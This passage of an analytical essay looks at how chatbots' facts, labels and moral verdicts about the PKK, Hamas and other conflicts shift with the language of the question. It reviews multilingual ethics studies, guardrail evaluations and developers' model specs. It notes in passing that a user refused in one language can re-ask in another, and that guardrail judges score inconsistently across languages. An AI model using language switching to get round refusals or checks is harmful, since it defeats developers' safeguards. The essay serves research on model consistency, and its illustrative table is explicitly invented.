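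But someone who has lived through a war differs from a volunteer in an online experiment. Israelis and Palestinians already have strong opinions, relatives with stories of their own and a constant supply of news. A figure of 14 instead of 20 for a strike in 2014 is unlikely to change what either group thinks of the war. Repeated differences in framing or a flat denial could matter more. Exposure to news from chatbots is also still limited. Chupilkin cites a 2026 Reuters Institute survey in which 10% of respondents had used a chatbot for news in the previous week.

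An experiment could separate the content of the answers from the audience. Researchers would collect a model's Hebrew and Arabic answers about the same strikes and have people translate each set into the other language. They would then randomly assign readers of each language to see either the answers originally written in their language or those translated from the other. If Hebrew and Arabic readers' beliefs differ more when each group reads its own language's answers than when both read the same set, the language effect is widening the gap. A third group in each language should read news reports about the strikes, because people who don't ask a chatbot will often read the news instead.

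That last comparison could make chatbots look better than their critics expect. The Turkish press seems to have reported hardly any of the deaths in these airstrikes, so a Turkish speaker who got even a low figure from GPT-3.5 would have learned that people had died. But a Turkish speaker who got the story of the 13 captives in the cave would have been worse informed than before.

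## Does the shift show that the model's values are incoherent?

A model's values, as the term is used here, are the stable patterns in what its answers approve and condemn, whether or not the model feels anything. They are strictly incoherent if changing only the language of a question changes whether the model accepts a moral claim about the same facts. Incoherence is different from bias, because a model can be biased in every language and still have one set of values, and it can be fair on average while approving an act in one language and condemning it in another.

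Few of the measured shifts meet that definition. Suppose a model says in Hebrew that an airstrike killed only fighters and approves of it, but says in Arabic that the same strike killed only civilians and condemns it. One principle, that killing civilians is wrong, could explain both verdicts. The answers contradict each other about what happened, as GPT-3.5's death tolls and denials did.

Differences in emphasis and wording are even easier to reconcile. One answer may dwell on the children an airstrike killed and another on the rockets that came before it, but both answers may rest on the view that both the rockets and the strike were crimes. A model could write "terrorist" in Turkish and "guerrilla" in Kurdish and still condemn the PKK's killing of schoolteachers equally in both languages.

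A model can answer the same question differently each time, so "accepts" and "rejects" have to refer to what it says in most of its answers. A model that calls an attack wrong in 95% of its Turkish answers and 65% of its Kurdish ones accepts the claim in both languages, though less reliably in Kurdish. If the figures are 80% and 30%, it accepts the claim in Turkish and rejects it in Kurdish, provided that rewording the question within each language doesn't have the same effect.

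The reversed answers about the Aegean islands come closest to meeting the definition of incoherence. But the question "Which side is justified?" mixes morality with law and history, so a model might favor Greece in Greek and Turkey in Turkish because its answers rely on different readings of a treaty.

### Hiding the name of the group

A decisive test would supply the facts and vary only the language and the name of the attacker. The version below is an illustration with invented results, and nobody appears to have run it. Each prompt describes one attack in full:

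*At eight in the morning, a member of an armed group fighting for its people's independence left a bomb on a commuter bus. It killed eleven passengers, three of them children. There were no soldiers or police on board, the group knew this, and it gave no warning.*

Half the prompts name the PKK, and the other half still use "an armed group". Each ends with a question, in Turkish or Kurmanji, about whether the bombing was wrong. Suppose the model had earlier been asked, without any facts, whether the PKK's attacks are wrong, and had said yes far more often in Turkish than in Kurmanji. For each explanation of that shift, the table shows the predicted percentage of answers that call the bombing wrong once the prompt supplies the facts.

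| Source of the shift | Name hidden: Turkish | Name hidden: Kurmanji | PKK named: Turkish | PKK named: Kurmanji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about what the PKK did | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Partiality for or against the PKK | 95 | 95 | 98 | 45 |
| The moral standard itself | 95 | 45 | 95 | 45 |

If the verdicts agree once the model has the facts, the original shift came from different beliefs, and the values may well be coherent. If they differ only when the prompt names the PKK, the model is partial. A simple measure of partiality subtracts the language gap with the name hidden from the gap with the name given:

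$$D=(w_{T}^{\text{named}}-w_{K}^{\text{named}})-(w_{T}^{\text{hidden}}-w_{K}^{\text{hidden}})$$

Here $w$ is the percentage of "wrong" answers in Turkish ($T$) or Kurmanji ($K$). In the partiality row, $D$ is 53 points. With 200 answers in each of the four cells, the standard error of $D$ would be about 4 points, so a much smaller effect would be detectable.

Partiality also meets the strict definition of incoherence, because the model's answers in Turkish accept that a bombing was wrong, while its answers in Kurmanji reject that claim about the same bombing. But this is a narrower failure than a changed moral standard, because its judgments of an anonymous bomber are the same in both languages.

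The test has some weaknesses. Models might condemn an attack this stark nearly every time in any language, so the researchers would also need harder cases, such as a bus carrying police officers or a bomb with a telephoned warning. Leaving out the group's name may not hide its identity, because a Kurmanji text about a people's independence already suggests the PKK. Setting the attack in an invented country would help, and so would asking the model afterwards which group it thought was responsible. Naming the group can also bring in beliefs that the description doesn't rule out, for instance about earlier attacks on the group's own people. Attributing the same bombing to a pro-government militia would be a useful check, since a model that favours the side each audience is presumed to support should then condemn it more in Kurmanji.

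The closest published experiment concerns politicians. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, inserted 1,319 politicians' names into the same 450 political sentences and had seven models judge, in six languages, how favourable each sentence was to the person named. The judgements varied with the name for every model in every language. They were biased in favour of left-wing politicians and against far-right ones, more strongly in Western languages than in the others. But judging whether a sentence is favourable to someone is a different task from judging whether a killing was wrong.

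### Full facts and different verdicts

Verdicts can change with the language even when the model has a full account of what happened. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) used 847 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese benchmark, translating each set into the other language. In one story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and supported them in Chinese.

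Nine models judged the stories in every combination of story language and reasoning language. The share of verdicts that changed ranged from 16% for the steadiest model to 37% for the least steady. Most models were more lenient in Chinese. The language of the written reasoning mattered more than the language of the story, as in the nuclear game.

The researchers then examined what had changed. Language models scored each story on concerns such as harm, equality and loyalty, and a regression estimated how the scores predicted a harsh verdict:

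$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\beta_0+\sum_d\beta_d x_d$$

$P$ is the chance that the model condemns the person who tells the story, and $x_d$ is the story's score on concern $d$. The constant $\beta_0$ reflects the model's general severity, and each $\beta_d$ reflects how much a concern affects its judgement. The severity changed with the language, but the order of the seven weights stayed much the same. The average rank correlation was 0.88, about what results when three pairs of neighbours in the ranking swap places. Li and colleagues call this "calibration drift, not value drift", meaning that the model applies the same values in each language but with different strictness.

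The distinction helps, but it doesn't make the model coherent. A judge who is stricter in English than in Chinese will still convict a borderline defendant in one language and acquit the same defendant in the other. Severity also can't explain all the changes. Switching the story language or the reasoning language moved Claude Sonnet 4's share of harsh verdicts by less than 3 percentage points on average, yet as many as 19% of its verdicts changed. If only its severity had changed, nearly all of those verdicts would have moved in the same direction, and the two numbers would have been closer. Many verdicts must have become harsher while others became milder. Small differences in translation could change the verdicts on borderline stories in both directions, and so could real differences in priorities. It is hard to tell which is responsible because the researchers asked each question only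 once.

The paper also seems inconsistent on this question. Its discussion denies that models adopt a different moral framework in Chinese, but its conclusion claims that the reasoning language brings out "genuinely different moral frameworks". The regression supports the discussion's more cautious claim.

The stories were about families and workplaces, so the percentages may not apply to war. If models were simply more lenient in Arabic than in Hebrew, they would judge both Hamas and the Israeli army more mildly in Arabic, which would favour neither side. Swapping the attacker in the bus test would distinguish this general leniency from partiality.

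Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, likewise found that judgements varied more than the reasons given for them. They tested 13 open models in six languages, including Arabic, and analysed the explanations from one of them, Qwen-3.5-27B. Its explanations appealed most often to consequences in every language except Hindi, where they appealed most often to duty. This suggests a shared way of arguing, but another language model classified the explanations, and an expert checked only 40 of them, in English and Hindi. A model's written reasons may also not reflect what produced its verdict.

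### A man who believes two things about London

*A Puzzle about Belief* (Kripke, 1979) presents a well-known philosophical puzzle about someone who agrees with a sentence in one language and denies its translation in another. In Kripke's example, Pierre grows up in France speaking only French, and what he hears about London leads him to agree that "Londres est jolie" (London is pretty). He later moves to an ugly part of London and learns English from his neighbours, without translating. He now agrees that "London is not pretty", but he keeps his old opinion because he doesn't realise that Londres and London are the same city.

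Pierre seems to have contradictory beliefs, yet he could be a brilliant logician and never find the mistake by logic. Kripke argues that the puzzle is real and that any account of belief has to deal with it, but he does not offer a solution.

The contradiction depends on assuming that a person's sincere agreement with a sentence is evidence that they believe it, and that the translated sentence makes the same claim. Anyone who compares a model's answers in Turkish and Kurdish makes the same two assumptions.

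Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, argues that Pierre lacks a piece of information but is consistent, because all his beliefs could be true together. They would all be true if Bristol had become beautiful and been renamed in honour of a Sir Ogdred Londer, the French called it Londres, and London had decayed into slums. Learning that he lived in that world would not surprise Pierre.

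This defence fits some of the airstrike answers well. A model that had failed to connect Sinjar's Turkish name, *Sincar*, with its Kurmanji name, *Şengal*, could give a different death toll for each and be no more inconsistent than Pierre. A researcher can check by asking the model whether both names refer to the same town. If it answers correctly and still gives different tolls, the defence no longer applies. The defence hardly works for Hamas or the PKK, because their names are almost the same in every language.

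It may not matter that Pierre learned about London partly by living there, whereas a model learns from text. In *A Puzzle about Desire (and Intention etc.)*, McGinn points out that Pierre could have formed both opinions by reading two books, one in English and one in French. McGinn also contends that the puzzle isn't specific to belief, so a person's desires could be divided in the same way. If so, the same might be true of values.

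According to *Pierre and circumspection in belief-formation*, a popular reply to Kripke is that people sometimes do hold contradictory beliefs. Lewis gives an example of his own in *Logic for Equivocators*. He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs could not all be true. He explains that his beliefs were divided into fragments, that different situations brought different fragments into use, and that no fragment contained all three. When he put the three together, he decided that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast to southwest.

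The language of the question may work like one of Lewis's situations. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* describes a version of the idea by the philosophers Elga and Rayo, in which a person can access different information under different conditions. For a model, being asked in Hebrew or in Arabic is plausibly such a condition.

Researchers could test whether Lewis's account fits a model by showing it its own Hebrew and Arabic answers about the same attack in one session and asking it to settle the disagreement, sometimes in Hebrew and sometimes in Arabic. If it reached the same conclusion in both languages, its values might be coherent when it considers both answers together. If it sided with the Hebrew answer in Hebrew and the Arabic answer in Arabic, separate fragments could no longer explain the shift. Even the same conclusion in both languages would be less reassuring than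 Lewis's change of mind, which lasted. An ordinary chat doesn't alter a model's parameters, so the next user would get the old disagreement again.

### People's verdicts change too

People can also give different verdicts on the same dilemma when the language changes. Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, asked 725 speakers of Spanish or English whether they would push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop a train from killing five others. In their native language 18% said they would, and in a foreign language 44% did. When they only had to divert the train with a switch, about 80% said they would sacrifice one person for five in either language. Both Spanish and English speakers were more willing to push the man in their foreign language, so Spanish or English culture can't explain the difference.

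Later studies suggest a weaker and less regular effect. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, combined results from 9,672 participants and found an effect of 0.32 standard deviations in dilemmas like the footbridge, roughly the difference between 20% and 31% of people pushing the man. They found no effect in dilemmas like the switch. *Beyond Trolleyology* cites another meta-analysis whose estimate for footbridge-type dilemmas was below the usual threshold for a small effect.

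Part of the disagreement comes from differences in how well people know the second language. Teitelbaum Dorfman, Kogan and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinguals on the footbridge*, reviewed 57 experiments. Nearly 85% of the experiments that tested personal dilemmas on people with intermediate skills found the effect, but results for highly proficient speakers followed no clear pattern. Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues (2023), in *Meanness trumps language*, found no effect in 52 students who had spoken Catalan and Spanish from an early age.

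Costa and colleagues think that a foreign language weakens the emotional response to pushing someone. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, also found weaker emotions, but these appeared in both dilemmas and did not explain the changed verdicts. They propose that a foreign language gives people less access to the moral and social norms they know. This sounds much like Lewis's fragments, since the person would still hold the prohibition on killing but be less likely to think of it.

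A changed verdict on a hard case is weak evidence that a model has no values, just as it would be for people who would push the man to save five only when asked in a foreign language. The comparison is limited, though, because the effect in people depends mainly on whether the language is foreign to them, and a model has no native language. Even if English counted as one, a foreign-language effect should shift Ukrainian and Russian answers in the same direction. Yet in Chupilkin's test on the war, the Ukrainian answers were far from the world average and the Russian ones were close to it. Li and colleagues compare their models' leniency in Chinese with the human effect, but judging others more mildly is different from being more willing to sacrifice one person for five.

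### One agent, several characters or no stable values?

A model whose values are fragmented would still be one agent, and correcting it would mean connecting the values it already has. Alternatively, it may have a separate character in each language, each with stable values. Greek answers that favour Greece and Turkish answers that favour Turkey fit this second possibility, particularly if they still do so when the question is reworded.

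If those characters resembled the people who speak the languages, a model's answers in Arabic should match Arabic speakers' judgments about as well as its answers in English match English speakers' judgments. Farid and colleagues tested this with dilemmas that native speakers had judged in each language. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' agreement with native speakers was 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The scores could be low because the models handled Arabic and Hindi poorly, but they don't support the idea that a question in Arabic produces a typical Arab moral outlook.

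The experiment on family disputes doesn't clearly show whether models take on a different character in each language, because its prompts all but assigned one. To get Chinese reasoning, Li and colleagues used prompts such as "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese". When they told models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards, the language effect shrank but didn't disappear. Role-play probably explains some of the effect.

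In the worst case, a model has no stable values in any language, and rewording a question changes its verdict about as often as translating it does. That may be true for questions about Kashmir, but not for those about Palestinian oppression or the war in Ukraine, on which the leading models kept to one side across languages.

One model can therefore fit different descriptions on different subjects. Missing connections seem the best explanation for the death tolls, and separate characters are most plausible for the Aegean islands. For Hamas, the PKK and the Taliban, nobody has collected the answers needed to tell which description fits.

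Lunardi and colleagues suggest that inconsistent answers may show a lack of understanding rather than bias. A model that doesn't understand a question still has to answer it, and trivial details may determine what it says. Kirova, Tang and Conway (2023), in *Are people really less moral in their foreign language?*, found that comprehension also matters when Russian speakers judge dilemmas in English.

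The evidence is mixed on whether models do worse in languages they know less well. The low scores that Farid and colleagues found in Arabic and Hindi suggest that they do. But *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* compared 19 models with 40 million human responses and found that the models agreed with people about as much in languages with little text as in those with a lot. Most models agreed only weakly with people in any language, so their agreement could not have fallen much in the languages with little text.

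The models tended to favour the side whose language the question was in. If they had only misunderstood the questions, they would have chosen Greece about as often in Turkish as in Greek. The obvious explanation for the consistent direction is slanted training text.

That reply is good but not conclusive, because confusion can also push answers consistently in one direction. A model that recognised only that the question was in Greek, and had to choose between "Greece" and "Turkey", might pick "Greece" because the word is associated with the language. A model that answers yes whenever it is unsure would agree that the PKK is a terrorist organisation, but it would also agree that the PKK is a resistance movement. Asking both questions would expose this second kind of confusion. To rule out the first, the model would have to explain the dispute correctly before giving its verdict.

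### Refusing to praise a killing

Some chatbots refuse to write in praise of a killing, and may cite a rule or give a moral reason, such as that killing civilians is wrong. A moral reason like this commits the model to more than a rule does, because it applies in every language and to every killer.

Suppose a user asks, in both Hebrew and Arabic, for one poem celebrating the gunmen of 7 October and another celebrating Baruch Goldstein, the Israeli settler who shot dead 29 Muslim worshippers in Hebron in 1994. If the model refuses all four requests, its behaviour fits its stated reason, that it won't praise murder. If it refuses only the 7 October poem in Hebrew and only the Goldstein poem in Arabic, the refusals depend on which audience the poem would offend, and the stated reason is at best incomplete. If it refuses both poems in Hebrew and writes both in Arabic, it treats the two sides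 equally but applies its objection to praising murder only in Hebrew.

No published study appears to have measured refusals of this kind across these languages, and Li and colleagues left refusals out of their analysis. Refusal rates on other subjects are hard to interpret as evidence of a model's values. A refusal may only reflect poor command of the language, as was probably the case for Mistral in Romansh, or it may hide a position, as it did for the Russian chatbot Alice in English.

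If a model refuses in one language to write a poem celebrating gunmen because they killed civilians, and writes it in another, the killings are still just as good a reason to refuse. But the inconsistency undermines the claim that the value behind the refusal determines what the model does. It also matters to a developer who relies on the model's values as a safeguard, because a user who gets a refusal in Hebrew can ask again in Arabic.

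A model can pass the strict test of coherence and still be a poor safeguard. If it refuses to write the Hamas poem 99% of the time in Hebrew and 90% of the time in Arabic, it usually refuses in both languages, but someone who asks in Arabic will get the poem ten times as often.

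## How could a model answer so that the language does not decide?

Developers have published rules that would prevent most of these shifts if their models followed them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, makes an objective point of view the default. On moral questions, a model should generally present the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. On sensitive topics, it should avoid subjective terms unless it is quoting someone or citing a specific source. Under that rule, a model wouldn't call the PKK's members "terrorists" in Turkish and "guerrillas" in Kurdish, but it could report in both languages who uses each word.

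Another rule is that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. It comes from a section on flattery and is aimed at models that agree with whatever opinion the user reveals. But the language of a question is arguably part of its phrasing, and a model that infers a user's sympathies from their use of Hebrew or Arabic makes much the same mistake.

Each rule in the document has a level of authority, and the context of a conversation can implicitly override rules at the lowest level, "guideline". OpenAI promises that in its own consumer products, localisation will not override any rule above that level, except to comply with the law. The promise covers the objectivity rule, but the rules that a model should give a range for an uncertain number and should not avoid a subject because it is controversial are only guidelines. So the promise alone wouldn't stop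 a local version of ChatGPT from giving vaguer death tolls, although under a separate rule, refusing to discuss controversial topics can count as steering the user. Companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models don't have to make the same promise. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates, and neither announcement mentions differences between languages. The August 2026 update clarifies how a model should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters when someone asks about an airstrike that never happened.

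Anthropic's similar document for its Claude models is called a constitution. By default, Claude should not share personal opinions on contested political topics. It should also never create a false impression through selective emphasis or technically true statements. This rule covers framing, since an answer about an airstrike can mislead by leaving out the children it killed. Claude's confidence should match the evidence, even when that means contradicting a government body's position. Claude should also avoid what the constitution calls "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy, so being equally evasive in every language would not meet the standard.

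### Even-handed in which language?

The companies' published tests of political bias mostly don't measure whether answers change with the language of the question. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair asked for help from opposite political positions, for example an argument for the Democrats' healthcare policy and one for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally helpful and detailed. Scores ranged from 66% for Llama 4 to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Anthropic's two models at 94% and 95%.

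Anthropic acknowledges that its test concentrated on current American politics and did not assess international contexts. The company doesn't state the language of the prompts, though the samples it prints are in English. It has released the test, so anyone could add pairs about the PKK in Turkish and Kurmanji.

A model might get a perfect score in both languages by writing equally good essays for and against the PKK on request, and still call it a terrorist organisation in Turkish and a liberation movement in Kurmanji when a user simply asks what the PKK is. A test for the language effect therefore has to compare answers to the same neutral question in both languages.

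OpenAI also has a test, which checks whether answers express personal political opinions, amplify a user's emotional language or cover a contested topic from one side, according to the press article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*. None of these criteria concerns differences between languages. Neither company appears to have published scores comparing its models' political answers in Hebrew with those in Arabic, or in Turkish with those in Kurdish.

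### Giving everyone the same number

Labels are in principle the easiest part to fix, because a model can say who uses each one in any language. Nobody appears to have measured how much an instruction to do this would narrow the gap between languages. Anthropic found that system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, can noticeably change how even-handed its answers are, so the instruction is worth trying. It would also need testing, because adding a single sentence can have unexpected effects, as it did in the nuclear game.

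When a model gives a death toll as a range, the range has to come from named reports, such as the Turkish news report and the Uppsala conflict database's entry for the strike on Sinjar. OpenAI wants models to use round numbers or ranges when they are unsure, and gives the example of how many species died out in the last ice age, where "100-150" is acceptable and "127" is not. But a model that has no reliable record of a strike could follow this guidance and still answer "5 to 15" in Hebrew and "10 to 20" in Arabic.

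For older events, a chatbot could look up the death toll in that database, which lists deadly incidents by date and place. This would help most where one side's press is silent, as the Turkish press mostly was about the Turkish strikes. However, the database may miss a strike that no foreign journalist covered.

For recent events, the system could search in English and in both sides' languages, whatever language the user writes in. It would need to use the local place names and detect when the reports disagree. Models rarely mention contradictions when they are only looking something up, but they do better when told to look for them. Östling and Kurfalı cite 2025 work by Lovering and colleagues in which the best models found about 60% of planted contradictions, although only about half of the contradictions they reported in ordinary documents were real. The comparison is loose because those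 models also reasoned at length before answering.

Searching in more languages can also add many copies of the same claim. Östling and Kurfalı describe a 2026 study by Schuster and colleagues in which repetition could make models prefer an unreliable source's claim to a credible source's. Instructions alone did not fix this, but further training reduced it. Suppose ten Turkish newspapers print the same ministry statement about events in a village, and one Kurdish outlet sends a reporter there. A chatbot should treat these as two accounts, but it may well treat them as ten against one.

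### When the model doesn't know

GPT-3.5 gave its worst answers about minor strikes, when it denied the event or described a different one. It would have been far better to answer, "I have no reliable record of this strike." OpenAI similarly ranks a confident right answer first, no answer second and a confident wrong answer last.

Honesty about ignorance doesn't remove the language effect, though. Give a right answer one point, no answer zero and a wrong answer minus $c$ points. If $p$ is the chance that the model's number is right, giving it is worthwhile when

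$$p-c(1-p)>0,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c=1$, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. If it has a 60% chance of recalling a strike's toll correctly in Arabic and 40% in Hebrew, it should give a number in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Both decisions follow this rule, but the Hebrew speaker learns less about the same strike.

To keep the user's language from deciding the answer, a system could first answer the question in Hebrew, Arabic and English, check the results against its sources, and draw up one short list of facts and attributed claims. It would then use that list to write the answer in the user's language. This takes several times as much computing, so a developer might reserve it for questions about conflicts. Writing the final answer could also bring the slant back, as ChatGPT-4's translations between Hebrew and English suggest.

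### Automated checks have a language effect too

Developers can't have people read every answer in every language, so they use guardrails, which are programs that check a model's input or output against a written policy. Many guardrails are themselves language models. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, published by Mozilla.ai and based on work by Roya Pakzad and Daniel Nissani, tested whether these guardrails work the same way in different languages.

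The researchers wrote 30 questions about asylum in English and translated them into Persian. Three models answered all 60 versions. Three guardrails scored each answer against a policy on matters such as accuracy and safety, once with the policy in English and once in Persian. One of the researchers, who is fluent in Persian, also scored the answers by hand. The table compares her average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, with those of the guardrail FlowJudge using the English policy.

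| Model that answered | Human: English answers | Human: Persian answers | FlowJudge: English answers | FlowJudge: Persian answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.53 | 4.31 | 4.83 | 4.72 |
| GPT-4o | 3.93 | 3.66 | 4.16 | 4.56 |
| Mistral Small | 4.10 | 3.55 | 4.20 | 4.65 |

The human rater found the Persian answers worse than the English ones for all three models, but FlowJudge scored the Persian answers higher for GPT-4o and Mistral Small. A developer who relied on FlowJudge would have concluded that these two models served Persian speakers better. With the policy in Persian, FlowJudge scored the two models' English and Persian answers almost equally, which would also have hidden the difference the human rater found.

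When only the language of the policy changed, the second guardrail, Glider, shifted its score for the same answer by at least two points in 78 of 180 cases. The third, which used GPT-5-nano to pass or fail each answer, changed its decision in about 15% of cases. FlowJudge's score moved by two points in only three cases, but it gave high scores to nearly everything, so it may have been stable only because it was lenient. The researchers ran Glider once, so some of its changes may be due to chance. They averaged three runs for GPT-5-nano.

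One guardrail using the Persian policy treated the user as Syrian, although the question mentioned no nationality. A guardrail that infers who the user is can bring back an assumption that a developer has trained out of the model.

This test was small, used one human rater, and covered asylum rather than armed movements. It is still a good reason not to rely on a guardrail to check that a model's answers match across languages. A developer should first give the guardrail the same answer in Turkish, Kurmanji and English and see whether the score stays the same. Checking for specific items, such as the year the PKK took up arms and who lists the group as a terrorist organization, is also likely to be more reliable than asking for an overall score.

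### The PKK in Turkish, Kurmanji and English

A short answer to "What is the PKK?" might read as follows:

*The PKK, or Kurdistan Workers' Party, is an armed organisation founded in 1978. It took up arms against the Turkish state in 1984, at first for an independent Kurdish state and later for autonomy and wider rights. The conflict has killed more than 40,000 people. The PKK killed civilians, including schoolteachers, and Turkish forces emptied many Kurdish villages in the 1990s. The Turkish government calls the PKK's campaign terrorism. Its supporters call it resistance to the suppression of Kurdish language and identity. In August 2026, Turkey, the United States and the European Union all listed it as a terrorist organisation. The PKK announced its dissolution in May 2025. A Turkish law of 2026 suspends or defers many cases against members, but only once the state confirms that the group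 has disarmed and ceased to exist.*

The Turkish and Kurmanji versions should contain the same sentences in the same order. The nouns need the most care. "Armed organisation" can be *silahlı örgüt* in Turkish and *rêxistina çekdar* in Kurmanji, and "members" can be *üye* and *endam*. These terms avoid both the Turkish state's *terörist* and the PKK's *gerîla*. The word for "terrorist" still appears in all three versions in the sentences that report who uses it.

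The main answer stays the same wherever the user lives. If the user is in Turkey, or asks about Turkish law, the model adds a sentence: *Turkish courts have treated praise of the PKK as terrorist propaganda, so sharing its symbols can lead to prosecution.* For a user in Cologne, it adds a sentence about the German ban instead. If the user asks about the law and the model doesn't know where they are, it should ask.

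Some users will ask for a yes or no answer on whether the PKK is a terrorist organisation. Listing the governments that call it one answers only part of the question. The model can add that if terrorism means deliberately killing civilians for political ends, the PKK has committed terrorist acts. It can also explain that people who reject the label for the organisation usually point to its political aims and its attacks on soldiers. This answer commits the model to a claim and gives Turkish and Kurdish speakers the same reasons, which they can accept or reject.

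The answer isn't neutral in every respect. A Turkish reader may object that it puts the emptied villages beside the murdered teachers as if they were equivalent, and a Kurdish reader may ask why it mentions no civilians killed by Turkish airstrikes. But if the model uses the same text in three languages, both readers are at least objecting to the same answer.

### What uniform answers would cost

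The most serious objection is that one answer for everybody would in practice be the English-language answer. English dominates the training text, and a model that settles the facts first would probably do much of its reasoning in English. OpenAI's rule does not rule this out. Under it, a model should give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it, but the acceptance of "Hamas is a resistance movement" depends on whether one counts Americans, Arabs or everybody. Anthropic worries that a model that talks to so many people could make their views more alike.

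A mistake is also harder to notice when it is the same in every language. At present, someone who asks in both Hebrew and Arabic can see that the answers conflict and start to doubt them. If both answers gave the same wrong death toll, each would seem to confirm the other.

I think the objection is right about the danger and wrong about the remedy.

The danger is real, but the present differences between languages offer little protection against it, since few people ask the same question in two languages. It would be better to have people from each side review the shared answer before release. They could apply Anthropic's existing standard that Claude should be able to describe each side's view in a way that side would recognise and support. If Kurdish reviewers don't recognise the view described in the sentence about the PKK's supporters, the developer should change the sentence in all three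 languages.

Attribution can also look like a refusal to call an atrocity what it is, so a model should attribute labels and disputed claims but state established facts directly. "Israel says that Hamas killed civilians on 7 October" would be a disgraceful sentence, because the killings are not in doubt. An answer can say that the attackers killed civilians and that the laws of war forbid targeting them. An answer about an Israeli strike that killed children should be just as direct about who killed them.

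That reply doesn't cover every case. OpenAI wants a model to state clearly that genocide is wrong, and to avoid taking a stance on most other moral questions. But people who argue about Gaza mostly agree that genocide is wrong, and disagree about whether Israel has committed it. On that question the model has to go back to attributing each position to the courts, governments and scholars who hold it, which some users will find evasive in any language.

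National law is the hardest constraint, because a government may forbid part of the shared answer or demand a particular label. A company that operates in Turkey might fear that even reporting the view of the PKK's supporters could lead to prosecution. OpenAI promises in its localisation policy that when the law requires an omission, ChatGPT will state in each response what kind of information is missing and why, and that it will also identify anything added. A user in Ankara would then at least know that something had been left out, but a government that forbids a statement may also object to the notice about its removal.

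Any such change should follow the user's location, so that a Turkish speaker in Berlin still gets the full answer.
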